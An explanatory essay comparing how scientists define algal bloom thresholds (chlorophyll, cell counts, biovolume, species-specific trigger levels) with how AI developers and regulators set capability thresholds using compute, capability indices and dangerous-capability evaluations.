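# Bloom thresholds and AI capability thresholds: one metric or several

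## What counts as a bloom, and what counts as a dangerous capability

An algal bloom is a rapid increase in the amount of algae in a lake, river or sea. Some blooms poison people and animals, so water managers want to know when one has begun, but scientists have never agreed on which measurement should define one. Some measure pigment, some count cells and some test for toxins, and these methods can give different answers about the same water. Several of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems have published policies that call for stronger safeguards once a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. They also have to choose what to measure and how much of it is too much. Scientists were arguing about blooms decades before anyone wrote such a policy, so their argument is a useful place to start.

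### What a bloom is

*The “H,” “A,” and “B” of a HAB* (Gorney, Graham and Murphy, 2023) describes algae as only distantly related organisms that live in water, have a simple structure and photosynthesise using the green pigment chlorophyll-a. Phytoplankton are the microscopic kinds that drift in the water. Cyanobacteria, once known as blue-green algae, are bacteria, though many people still call them algae. They are the main worry in fresh water because several kinds produce toxins.

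Almost every body of water contains some algae, and the rest of the aquatic food web depends on them, so only an excess counts as a bloom. With warmth, light and enough nutrients (often phosphorus or nitrogen from fertiliser and sewage), a population can grow a thousandfold or even a millionfold and then collapse, according to *Algal bloom dynamics*, an encyclopedia article on marine blooms.

A dense bloom can turn water green, red, brown or yellow, or leave a scum on the surface that looks like spilled paint. The simplest definition, as Gorney and colleagues put it, is "if you can see it, it's a bloom". But it can miss cyanobacteria that grow on the bottom of a lake or river, or that bloom in deep water and never float to the surface. A scum that is obvious in the morning can be gone a few hours later. In winter, brown diatoms (algae with glassy shells) bloom under the ice of Lake Erie,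 on the US-Canada border. *A tale of two blooms* (Zepernick, McKay and colleagues, 2024) recounts that observers first mistook them for plumes of sediment. The colour of the water also doesn't show whether it contains toxins.

Blooms do harm in several separate ways, and the best known is poisoning. Cyanobacteria of the genus *Microcystis* can produce microcystins, toxins that damage the liver. In August 2014, Toledo, Ohio, warned residents not to drink their tap water because of these toxins. In the sea, toxins from algae build up in shellfish that people eat.

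A bloom can do harm without producing a toxin. When it dies, microbes decompose the algae and use up oxygen in the water, which can kill fish in large numbers. Some diatoms injure or clog the gills of fish. Gorney and colleagues describe how *Cladophora*, a green alga that produces no toxin, can wash ashore, rot and shelter the bacterium that causes botulism, which then kills birds.

These harms need not rise and fall together. Oxygen loss depends heavily on how much algae there is to decompose, while poisoning depends on which species is present and how much toxin it makes. Many blooms are harmless or provide food for animals.

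### No official threshold

No official threshold marks the point at which algae become a bloom. The definitions in use fall into four broad kinds:

- **Pigment:** a bloom is present when the concentration of chlorophyll-a, a stand-in for the total amount of algae, passes a set value.
- **Cell count:** a bloom is present when a given volume of water holds more than a set number of cells of a species or group.
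- **Departure from normal growth:** a bloom is present when algae are well above their usual level for that place and season, the approach that *Summer Algal Blooms in Shallow Estuaries* applied to five estuaries in Denmark.
- **Harmful effect:** a bloom is present when the algae damage people, animals or the ecosystem, or produce enough toxin to do so.

Researchers have long disagreed about how to define a bloom. At a workshop led by the oceanographer Theodore Smayda, part of an international conference on toxic marine plankton, opinions varied on what a modern definition should stress. *Has There Been a Global Expansion of Algal Blooms?* (Smayda and White, 1990) reported a call for two definitions, one for science, based on differences from normal abundance, and one for human affairs, based on the effects of blooms on public health, fisheries and fish farming. The scientific definition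 was hard to apply because nobody can say what is normal without years of monitoring.

Smayda returned to the subject in a 1997 commentary titled "What is a bloom?". He called the criteria then in use subjective and arbitrary, and argued that a bloom is more than a matter of biomass, the total mass of algae. The second point matters more for choosing a metric. A committee can resolve arbitrary criteria by agreeing on a number, but if a bloom is more than biomass, even a perfectly accurate measurement of total algae won't fully settle whether there is one.

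Zepernick and colleagues concluded in a 2024 literature review that there is still "no objective and universal metric" for a bloom. Using *Microcystis* as their test case, they found six definitions, including visible scum, satellite readings of pigment, pigment combined with toxins, and the dominance of one genus in genetic sequencing data. They also concluded that researchers rarely state which definition they are using.

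Zepernick and colleagues point to a survey that reported 37 cyanobacterial blooms in cold waters without supporting figures for chlorophyll or cell numbers. They argue that at least one of the 37 was probably a population that is routinely abundant in that lake. They also describe "bloom-chasing", in which researchers travel across a lake until they find discoloured water and only then start measuring. Such a study may report precise numbers, but the researchers have already judged by eye that there is a bloom.

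Gorney and colleagues doubt that a single definition is possible at present, because swimmers, dog owners and drinking-water plant operators worry about different things. They ask anyone who reports a bloom to name the indicator and threshold they used. An abstract from the Society for Freshwater Science (2026) describes the meaning of "harmful algal bloom" as often indistinct for rivers, where blooms have only recently become a broad concern.

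### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A model that can help a biologist with legitimate work may also be able to help someone make a weapon. A safety framework is a developer's published policy for dealing with such risks. It defines capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards, and describes those safeguards.

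Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, centres on a table that pairs capability thresholds with safeguards. The first version came out in September 2023, and the current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026. One row covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The matching safeguards include filters that block dangerous exchanges, controls on who may bypass those filters, and security against theft of the model.

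Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. These evaluations test whether the model could cause severe harm or help someone cause it. An evaluation may be a set of expert questions, a practical task that the model attempts alone, or a trial that compares people working with the model to people working without it.

Frameworks differ in what they require once a model reaches a threshold. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches the second threshold, "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing,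 work with outside experts and tighter security.

Anthropic's commitments are looser in one respect. Anthropic (2026) calls its framework voluntary and separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company does not promise to follow those recommendations if its competitors ignore them.

Bloom thresholds and capability thresholds both deal with potential harm. Gorney and colleagues observe that people who call a bloom harmful often mean that it is potentially harmful, and a dangerous capability is something that a model *could* do if someone asked, or if its safeguards failed. A bloom differs in that the algae are physically in the water, but in both cases people usually have to decide before the damage occurs, based on a proxy measurement.

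Developers have also had trouble saying which measurement that is. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on the evaluations that will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Its policy calls for analysis and argument instead, and Anthropic concedes that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research ability. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like"; Smayda had also used the word "subjective" about blooms in 1997.

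A sharper case came in November 2026, over a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. The company's technical report on its newest released model, dated one day earlier, concluded with some uncertainty that the model had not met it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the technical report covers a single model and the investor statement covers where the research is heading. Still, the answer to whether Anthropic has reached the threshold depends on which evidence counts.

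### Two kinds of inconsistency

When people say that bloom definitions are inconsistent, they tend to run together two problems that need different remedies.

Some definitions of a bloom differ only in where they set the cut-off on the same metric. Published definitions have used chlorophyll cut-offs from 5 to 100 micrograms per litre. This twentyfold range is fairly easy to handle. Every lake that exceeds 100 also exceeds 5, so every bloom on the shorter list is also on the longer one, and both rank the lakes in the same order. The remaining disagreement is about how cautious to be, and anyone who has the reading can apply the cut-off they prefer.

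The harder problem is that people use different metrics altogether. For example, one lake might have 60 micrograms of chlorophyll per litre, all from harmless green algae, while another has 4 micrograms, much of it from a toxic species. The first lake would rank higher on chlorophyll but lower on a toxin test. No chlorophyll cut-off will flag the toxic lake and pass the harmless one. Publishing the chlorophyll reading won't help either, because it doesn't measure the toxin. Smayda and White listed *Dinophysis*, a kind of marine plankton, as a real example of toxicity at low cell numbers.

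Actual disputes can be messier, as the 2015 bloom in western Lake Erie shows. Researchers who sampled all summer recorded more than 100 micrograms of chlorophyll per litre at the peak, around the start of August. The US Environmental Protection Agency sampled the area once a month, and its visit on August 11 came after the peak. Zepernick and colleagues tested the agency's data against their proposed definition, which requires the total volume of algal cells to be more than 5% above the long-term median. The volume was too low, so a bloom that other scientists had described as large did not qualify.

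Zepernick and colleagues attribute this mainly to timing, and a visit a week earlier might well have changed the result. But their figures suggest that the choice of metric mattered too. On 11 August, when cell volume looked unremarkable, chlorophyll still averaged about 43 micrograms per litre, more than twice the long-term summer median of about 17. The readings come from two separate sampling programmes, so the comparison is rough. They also caution that the amount of chlorophyll in each cell varies with the health of the algae, and that chlorophyll and cell volume are not interchangeable.

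AI evaluations can have the same two problems. Two developers might set different pass marks on the same biology test, and anyone who saw the scores could compare their decisions. Or one developer might rely on the test while another measures how much the model improves novices' performance. A model could score very well on written questions but give a novice little practical help in a laboratory, and changing the pass mark would not reveal that.

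Any threshold can produce two kinds of error. If a kitchen smoke alarm sounds because someone has burnt the toast, that is a false alarm, and if it stays silent during a fire, that is a miss. A more sensitive alarm will miss fewer fires but give more false alarms.

Water managers face this trade-off whenever they choose a cut-off. Gorney and colleagues note that precautionary warnings protect some people but can needlessly deprive others of drinking water, irrigation or recreation. A missed bloom can sicken swimmers or kill a dog. For an AI developer, a false alarm delays a useful model or burdens it with unnecessary safeguards, while a miss could let a dangerous model reach the public.

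However, making an ordinary smoke alarm more sensitive to smoke does not enable it to detect carbon monoxide, the odourless gas that a faulty boiler can give off, so the household needs a second detector. Choosing a better cut-off for chlorophyll, or for a test score, may leave a similar gap, because one metric might stay below its threshold while a danger grows that several metrics would have shown.

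## Measures of total amount: chlorophyll and general capability scores

Chlorophyll-a is the most common metric for blooms. All algae contain it, so one measurement covers them all without anyone having to identify species. Legislators and researchers have wanted an equally convenient metric for AI, and have mostly relied on the amount of computation used to train a model or on a score that summarises what the model can do. All of these metrics are totals, or close to it, so very different blooms or models can have the same value.

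### Measuring chlorophyll

The standard method for measuring chlorophyll is a laboratory test. *Carbon dioxide reduction by photosynthesis undetectable even during phytoplankton blooms* (Münzner, Langenheder and colleagues, 2023) describes the version used at Lake Erken in Sweden. A technician pours lake water through a fine filter to catch the algae, then soaks the filter in acetone to dissolve the pigment. An instrument then shines light through the green liquid. Chlorophyll-a strongly absorbs red light at 664 nanometres, so the more of that light the liquid absorbs, the more pigment it contains. Readings at three other wavelengths correct for cloudiness and related pigments.

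Filtering also concentrates the sample. If the pigment from a litre of lake water ends up in 10 millilitres of extract, it is a hundred times more concentrated, so 1,000 micrograms per litre in the extract means 10 in the lake. But pigment breaks down as algae die, and the remains can interfere with the reading. *Defining and detecting undesirable disturbance in the context of marine eutrophication* (Tett, Gowen and colleagues, 2007) warns that the name "chlorophyll a" implies more precision than routine surveys usually achieve.

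A fluorescence probe estimates chlorophyll in the water without a laboratory test for each reading. It shines blue light into the water, and the algae give off some of that energy as red light, which a sensor measures. A probe on a buoy can take a reading every few minutes for months. However, algae glow less in bright sunshine, and cyanobacteria glow weakly for the amount of chlorophyll they hold, so operators have to calibrate the probe against laboratory samples.

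Satellites cover the most water, and one image can show an entire lake. They record the colour of sunlight returning from a lake or sea, and software estimates the chlorophyll from the balance of colours. The estimates tend to be weakest in the dense blooms that managers most want to see. *Observation of Harmful Algal Blooms with Ocean Colour Radiometry* (Bernard, Kudela and colleagues, 2021) reports that robust methods for estimating chlorophyll in such water are not readily available. Scientists also cannot correct accurately enough for the atmosphere over many affected waters.

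Shallow water can also distort satellite estimates of chlorophyll. In November 1978 an early ocean-colour satellite sensor recorded an area off south-west Florida during a red tide, a bloom of toxic marine algae. NASA notes that the sensor appears to have overestimated the chlorophyll there, perhaps because light reflected off the seabed and sediment in the water.

For some kinds of harm, the total amount is the right thing to measure. The EPA cites compelling evidence from Chesapeake Bay, on the US east coast, that water becomes clearer and oxygen levels rise when chlorophyll falls substantially. Dense algae of any species can also shade out underwater grasses.

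### Where the cut-offs come from

The published cut-offs of 5, 10 and 100 micrograms per litre come from work on different waters, and most of that work had a purpose other than warning people about blooms, so they are not strict, medium and lenient versions of one rule.

Münzner and colleagues used a threshold of 10 micrograms to screen for blooms at Erken. They took it from *Defining ecologically relevant water quality targets for lakes in Europe* (Poikane, Portielje and colleagues, 2014), which addressed a legal question. European law requires countries to bring their lakes to "good" ecological status, so regulators needed to know how much algae a lake in good condition could hold.

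Poikane and colleagues collected 810 lake-years of data (a lake-year is one lake in one year) from nine countries. They looked for the chlorophyll level at which lakes begin to lose their underwater plants, cyanobacteria take over, or clear water turns murky. In shallow lakes, for example, plants dominated 60–70% of the lakes with little chlorophyll, but only 20% of those with 30 micrograms per litre. They set the threshold at 21 micrograms, where the share fell below half. Across all the effects, they put the greatest changes at 21–23 micrograms for lakes with a mean depth under 3 metres, and at 10–12 micrograms for lakes with a mean depth between 3 and 15 metres.

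The familiar chlorophyll limit of 10 micrograms per litre is therefore a target for moderately deep lakes, and it applies to an average over the growing season, typically from three or four samples. A bloom alarm usually acts on a single reading. At Erken in 2018, chlorophyll ranged from 1.9 to 11.95 micrograms per litre and passed 10 only once, on 8 August. Two weeks earlier it had reached 9.56. The readings averaged below 10, so the lake met the target, but the 8 August reading would count as a bloom if 10 were also the alarm threshold.

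In 1994 a British task team proposed a summer limit for coastal waters of 10 milligrams of chlorophyll per cubic metre, which is the same concentration as 10 micrograms per litre. The limit was meant to help identify places at risk from nutrient pollution. Although the figure is the same, it predates the European lake study by twenty years and was proposed for a different purpose.

The highest cut-off, 100, appears to come from Parker and Tett (1987), in *Exceptional plankton blooms*, a volume about the coastal waters of Europe and the north-east Atlantic. As the title suggests, it was meant for exceptional events, and an ordinary bloom could fall well below it.

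The lowest, 5, appears to come from *Formation of harmful algal blooms cannot be explained by allelopathic interactions*, which pooled experiments on whether algae start blooms by poisoning their competitors. With few exceptions, the poisons had a significant effect only at the very high cell densities typical of blooms. An analysis like this needs a threshold between ordinary and bloom densities, but that threshold doesn't have to be suitable for deciding when to close a beach.

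None of these cut-offs would work in the open ocean. Near Bermuda, chlorophyll in the yearly bloom peaks at about 0.5 micrograms per litre, a tenth of the lowest cut-off.

Copies of the encyclopedia article that lists these cut-offs disagree about the units. Some give milligrams per litre, which would make every threshold a thousand times higher. That cannot be right, because the highest seasonal average in the European lake data was 220 micrograms (0.22 milligrams) per litre, far below a threshold of 5 milligrams. Somebody probably misread the marine scientists' "milligrams per cubic metre".

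### What the total leaves out

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two lakes both have 12 micrograms of chlorophyll per litre. The first contains a harmless green alga with large cells, each holding 6 picograms of chlorophyll (a picogram is a millionth of a microgram), so there are 2 million cells per litre. The second contains a toxic strain of *Microcystis*, whose small cells hold 0.3 picograms each, so there are 40 million cells per litre. If each of those cells also carries 0.1 picograms of microcystin, every litre contains 4 micrograms of liver toxin, while the first lake has none. A manager who had only the chlorophyll readings would have to treat the two lakes alike.

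The amount of pigment in each cell varies with light and the health of the algae, and cells in dim light often make more. If the cells in the first lake doubled their pigment during two cloudy weeks, the chlorophyll reading would rise to 24 even if the number of cells stayed the same.

Algae that are toxic at low cell numbers, such as *Dinophysis*, barely affect total chlorophyll. Tett and colleagues put the danger level for highly toxic species in shellfish waters at a few hundred or a few thousand cells per litre. Even if each cell held 50 picograms of chlorophyll, a thousand cells per litre would add only 0.05 micrograms per litre, too little for any practical chlorophyll cut-off to detect.

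Tett and colleagues judged that the 1994 British limit could not adequately identify harm, because a bulk measurement gives little information about which organisms have increased and which have declined. Poikane and colleagues had the same problem, so to find out when cyanobacteria were taking over a lake, they had to examine samples under a microscope and work out each group's share. Their chlorophyll target is based on that work, but it gives only the odds of such a takeover in lakes of a certain type.

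The second lake in the Swedish study shows that a lake without a bloom can hold far more algae than a lake with one. Münzner and colleagues had no reliable chlorophyll data for Erssjön, a small brown-water lake, so they defined a bloom there by the number of cells of one nuisance species, *Gonyostomum semen*. In summer 2018 Erssjön held between 8.8 and 13.5 cubic millimetres of algae per litre and had no bloom by that definition, whereas Erken had a bloom in August with 1.1 cubic millimetres per litre.

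### Training compute as a legal threshold

An AI model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. For a standard language model, engineers estimate it by multiplying the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) by the number of text fragments the model trains on, then by six, the number of operations each parameter needs per fragment.

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer has extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York have since written the same number into their laws on frontier AI.

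Compute appeals to legislators for much the same reasons that chlorophyll appeals to lake managers. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a developer can measure compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. Two honest engineers should get roughly the same answer. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold exempts most universities and small companies. And for several years, models trained with more compute were usually more capable.

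That relationship has since loosened, because researchers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same number of operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that pace, a model that needed 10^25 operations could be built two years later with the same abilities and only about an eighth as many operations, which would put it well under the EU threshold.

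The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each fragment of text and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it had built from V3 with comparatively little further training. R1 performed about as well in mathematics and programming as o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time.

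Reasoning models weaken the threshold in another way. They work through a problem at length before answering, and they generally do better on hard problems when given more time. The extra operations happen when somebody uses the model, so they don't count as training. Two people can therefore get different levels of ability from the same model, depending on how much computation they use on each question.

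Ability per operation varies, much as chlorophyll per cell does. Pigment rises and falls with the light, but training has mostly become more efficient, so the models that fall below a fixed compute threshold become more capable each year. Toh and Jain conclude that compute "should set a floor, not a ceiling". A very large training run is reason enough for caution, but a small one doesn't show that a model is safe.

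Another option is to use a relative threshold instead of a fixed number. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. This threshold moves as the best systems improve, but someone has to measure performance.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The average of a model's test scores is a misleading measure of performance because developers don't all run the same tests. A weak model that took only easy tests could have a higher average than a strong one that took only hard ones. A test also stops distinguishing between good models once they all score close to 100%.

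Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index to deal with this. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have long needed to compare students who sat different papers. It has four steps:

1. Epoch collects the published and in-house scores of many models on dozens of tests. The resulting table has a row for each model, a column for each test and a great many gaps.
2. It assumes that each model has a single number for its ability. Each test has a difficulty and a slope, which describes how quickly scores rise as ability increases.
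3. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores at once.
4. Epoch stretches the scale so that two reference models land on chosen values. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, gets 150. Stronger models score above 150.

The formula that links these numbers is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

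When a model's ability equals a test's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. On a test with a slope of 0.1, a model 10 points above the test's difficulty should score about 73%, and a model 20 points above it about 88%. The curve flattens towards the top, so the last few percentage points on an easy test make little difference to the index.

The gaps in the table matter less than they would in an average. If an old model and a new one were never given the same test, Epoch can still compare them through other models that share tests with each. It can therefore place several years of models on one scale and track how fast the index rises.

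The second step assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, which makes sense only if models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others. The index hides differences between a model's strengths and weaknesses. For example, two models might take ten tests with the same difficulty and a slope of 0.1. One scores 50% on all ten, and the other scores 50% on nine and 90% on the tenth, a biology test. The second model's average is 54%, which puts it 1.6 points higher on the index. On the biology test alone, it would be 22 points higher. Like the manager with two equal chlorophyll readings, someone who saw only the index would think the two models nearly identical.

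### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, summarises a model's capability as a length of time, which is easier to picture. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time.

METR uses a set of tasks, mostly in software, that take people from a few seconds to many hours. It times skilled people on the tasks, or estimates the time where it has no recording. It then has the model attempt each task several times and plots the success rate against the human time. Success generally falls as tasks get longer, so METR fits a smooth curve and finds the task length at which it crosses 50%.

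A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds on only half of the tasks that take human experts two hours, so it is not reliable on tasks of that length. The model itself may finish them in minutes. METR also publishes the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is much shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025, the 50% horizon was about an hour and the 80% horizon was about 15 minutes.

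By February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with a plausible range of 6 to 98 hours. The model had succeeded at most of the tasks, and few were long enough to show where it would start to fail. Like METR's estimates, satellite estimates of chlorophyll become less certain towards the top of the scale, where the decision matters most.

The time horizon is narrower than the Epoch index, since it covers software and closely related work. This is an advantage when assessing dangers that would require a model to finish long software tasks, such as speeding up AI research or running a long cyberattack by itself. The metric is fairly directly relevant to both, as chlorophyll is to oxygen loss, but much less relevant to whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen.

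### A narrow biology model

All three AI metrics work poorly for a model that is powerful in one field and useless elsewhere. One example is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California and its partners released in February 2025. It learned from DNA instead of ordinary text. It can predict the effects of mutations and write new genetic sequences, but it can't hold a conversation or fix a computer program.

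The model's largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual calculation, training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the EU threshold and about a fiftieth of the American one. The Epoch index has no meaningful value for this model because the model cannot process the questions in most of the tests, and its time horizon on METR's tasks would be roughly zero.

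Those results don't make Evo 2 dangerous. It is a research tool that takes expertise to use, and its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data as a precaution. They took that precaution because they saw a possible hazard, one that had nothing to do with general ability. In September 2025 researchers reported that they had used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. Such viruses are harmless to people, but designing a working virus is the sort of ability that a biological threshold is meant to detect, and a general score would not detect it.

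The American executive order of 2023 partly addressed this by setting a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than for other models. Evo 2 would have exceeded this threshold more than twentyfold. Toh and Jain (2026) similarly propose stricter controls for a system specialised in a field such as biological design than for a general-purpose system of equal capability. Poikane and colleagues had taken much the same approach to lakes, setting different chlorophyll targets for deep and shallow ones.

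A lower threshold of this kind still measures only an amount. It would apply equally to a model that designs enzymes for washing powder and to one that designs viruses, provided both had trained on enough biological data. It also works only if the regulator knows what kind of model it is dealing with, which the compute figure doesn't show. The revoked order at least treated biological models separately. The California and New York laws have no separate threshold for them, so under their 10^26 rule a model like Evo 2 would not count as frontier AI.

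## Measures of one hazard: cell counts and tests in a single field

A water manager worried about one toxic species can count its cells instead of measuring all the pigment in the water. Similarly, an AI developer worried about biological weapons can test a model's ability in biology instead of its overall ability. These measures are much more relevant to the danger, but someone has to choose the species or field in advance, and each one needs its own threshold.

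### Counting cells

Scotland monitors the sea around its shellfish farms mainly by microscope. According to the Scottish Government's *Algal toxins*, staff collect half a litre of seawater with a sampling tube or a bucket and add iodine to preserve the cells. In the laboratory, a technician pours a portion, typically 50 millilitres, into a chamber, waits for the algae to sink, then identifies and counts the potentially toxic kinds.

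Fifty millilitres is a twentieth of a litre, so each cell in the chamber represents 20 cells per litre of seawater. Scotland's threshold for *Alexandrium*, a genus of swimming, single-celled algae whose toxins can cause paralysis, is 40 cells per litre, or two cells in the chamber. If the sea held exactly 40 cells per litre, scattered at random, about one 50-millilitre portion in seven would contain none. At 60 cells per litre, one portion in five would still contain fewer than two. Chance matters far less for *Pseudo-nitzschia*, a diatom that can produce a toxin causing memory loss, because its threshold of 50,000 cells per litre corresponds to 2,500 cells in the chamber.

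A flow cytometer is faster. It sends water through a narrow channel so that cells pass a laser one at a time, and sensors record how each cell scatters light and how its pigments glow. Many species produce similar readings on a basic instrument, so some versions also photograph every cell. In *Observations of HABs in the Shetland Islands, IFCB installation and operation*, Whyte and Davidson describe setting one up in a former hatchery pumphouse in Shetland, north of mainland Scotland, with software to sort the pictures.

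Genetic assays identify a species by its DNA. In the most common kind, quantitative PCR, a machine repeatedly copies a stretch of DNA found only in that species, roughly doubling the amount each cycle, until a sensor can detect it. A sample that reaches this point ten cycles before another began with about a thousand times as much of the DNA. To convert the result into a cell count, the laboratory also needs to know how many copies of that stretch each cell carries, which can vary.

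These assays can identify algae that are hard or impossible to tell apart under a microscope. *Co-occurrence of the West European (Gr. III) and North American (Gr. I)* (2010) reports that toxic and harmless types of *Alexandrium* live together in Shetland waters and look the same. *Azadinium*, which produces a different group of toxins, is so small and indistinct that Scotland's technicians don't routinely count it. Food Standards Scotland has tried a genetic assay for one *Azadinium* species. The assay detected low levels of the species when absorbent bags hung in the sea had also picked up its toxins, but it still needed testing on a dense bloom.

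### Allowing for the size of the cells

A cell count weights all cells equally, whatever their size. Suppose one species has round cells 5 micrometres across, about the size of *Microcystis*, and another has round cells 50 micrometres across. Each larger cell has a thousand times the volume of a smaller one. At 1,000 cells per millilitre, the small species would occupy about 0.07 cubic millimetres per litre of water, and the large one about 65. Lake Erken in Sweden had a bloom at 1.1 cubic millimetres per litre, so the same count would put the small species far below that level and the large one far above it.

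Biovolume, the total volume of the cells, corrects for this. A technician measures some cells of each species, calculates their average volume from the nearest simple shape, such as a sphere or a cylinder, and multiplies it by the count. Unlike chlorophyll, biovolume doesn't rise just because the cells have made more pigment in dim light. But it takes longer to measure, and errors in width cause larger errors in volume. Measuring a spherical cell 10% too wide makes its calculated volume 33% too large.

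The World Health Organization used to set guidance levels for cyanobacteria in fresh water by cell count. The lowest level for bathers was 20,000 cells per millilitre, which *A Prospective Study of Marine Phytoplankton and Reported Illness Among Recreational Beachgoers* traces to a study of people exposed to cyanobacteria. Very small species can exceed that count while adding little biomass, and the organisation's 2021 guidance gives alert levels in biovolume or chlorophyll instead.

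Biovolume, like chlorophyll, barely detects algae that are toxic even when scarce. Forty *Alexandrium* cells, each 30 micrometres across, would have a total volume of only about 0.0006 cubic millimetres. For these species, monitoring programmes have continued to use cell counts, with a separate threshold for each kind.

### A threshold for each species

A single number could not serve as the threshold for all harmful blooms. *New tools and recommendations for a better management of harmful algal blooms* (2023) sorts them into three types: those that produce dangerous amounts of toxin even when sparse, those that do so only when dense, and those that do harm through quantity alone, without any toxin. *Alexandrium* and *Dinophysis*, whose toxins cause vomiting and diarrhoea, can belong to the first type.

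Scottish scientists set their thresholds by comparing past cell counts with the toxins found in shellfish. *Risk assessment of the Scottish monitoring programme for marine biotoxins in shellfish* (Holtrop, Swan and colleagues, 2016) explains that the threshold for *Alexandrium* is very low because some strains are highly toxic, whereas *Pseudo-nitzschia* becomes a concern only in fairly dense blooms. Monitors in Washington State further divide *Pseudo-nitzschia* by cell size. *SoundToxins* describes an alert level for the small-celled species twenty times that for the large-celled ones.

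| Organism | Place | Threshold (cells per litre) | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alexandrium* | Scotland | 40 | More frequent shellfish tests |
| *Alexandrium* | Washington State | Any | Immediate report |
| *Alexandrium* | Iceland | 500 | Recommended closure |
| *Dinophysis* | Scotland | 100 | More frequent shellfish tests |
| *Karenia brevis* | Florida | 5,000 | Closure of shellfish beds |
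| *Pseudo-nitzschia* | Scotland | 50,000 | More frequent shellfish tests |
| *Pseudo-nitzschia*, small-celled | Washington State | 1,000,000 | Immediate report |

The alert level for small-celled *Pseudo-nitzschia* in Washington is 1,000 cells per millilitre, or a million per litre, which is 25,000 times the Scottish threshold for *Alexandrium*. The threshold for *Karenia brevis*, the alga that causes Florida's red tides, is between the two.

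The thresholds also depend on what officials do when a count exceeds them. In Scotland, a high count can lead staff to increase shellfish testing to weekly, but a farm has to close only if the toxin in the shellfish exceeds a legal limit. Iceland's threshold for *Alexandrium* is more than twelve times higher, but exceeding it leads to a recommendation to stop harvesting. An unnecessary test costs much less than an unnecessary closure, so officials can accept more false alarms from a threshold for testing.

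Some differences are harder to justify. England and Wales use 150,000 cells per litre for *Pseudo-nitzschia*, three times the Scottish figure, although both trigger levels serve the same monitoring scheme. *The Presence of Pseudo-nitzschia australis in North Atlantic Aquaculture Sites* suggests that different levels for different groups of species may be better, because one group accounts for most of the toxin found in farmed Scottish shellfish.

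Even a threshold for a single species depends on its cells being about equally toxic. *Evaluation of Passive Samplers as a Monitoring Tool for Early Warning* reports that the amount of toxin in each cell of a single *Dinophysis* species at one place can vary up to tenfold over a season, so 100 cells per litre in one month could carry the same amount of toxin as 10 in another. *Dinophysis* is also very patchy, so a sample can easily miss it. For these reasons the paper advises against using trigger levels for *Dinophysis* at all, even to decide when to start testing shellfish.

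### How much warning a count gives

A cell count is most useful if it rises before the shellfish become dangerous. Shetland produces about three-quarters of Scotland's farmed shellfish, and its experience with *Alexandrium* and *Dinophysis* has been quite different.

*Shellfish toxicity in UK waters* (Davidson and Bresnan, 2009) reports that mussel farms in Orkney and Shetland have had to close when *Alexandrium* was below 2,000 cells per litre. A threshold of 40 cells per litre is well below that figure, so a rising count can prompt extra tests before the mussels become unsafe.

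The low threshold also produces many false alarms. Between 2010 and 2018, almost 24% of Scottish seawater samples exceeded it, but only 1% of shellfish samples exceeded the legal limit for paralytic toxins. The seawater and shellfish samples came from different places and times, so the comparison is rough. Holtrop and colleagues suggest that harmless strains or species may explain much of the gap. The Scottish Government's *Scotland's Marine Atlas* (2011) reports that large *Alexandrium* blooms in Shetland in 2009 did not appear to put any toxin into the shellfish sampled there.

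*Dinophysis* caused the opposite problem in July 2013, when strong westerly winds drove an offshore bloom onto the Shetland coast. Davidson, Whyte and colleagues (2021), in *HABreports*, found that cell counts and toxins in the mussels rose together, in less than the week between monitoring rounds. The highest toxin reading was more than 43 times the legal limit. Farms harvested mussels before anyone knew they were contaminated, and seventy people reported symptoms after eating at a restaurant chain in London and south-east England.

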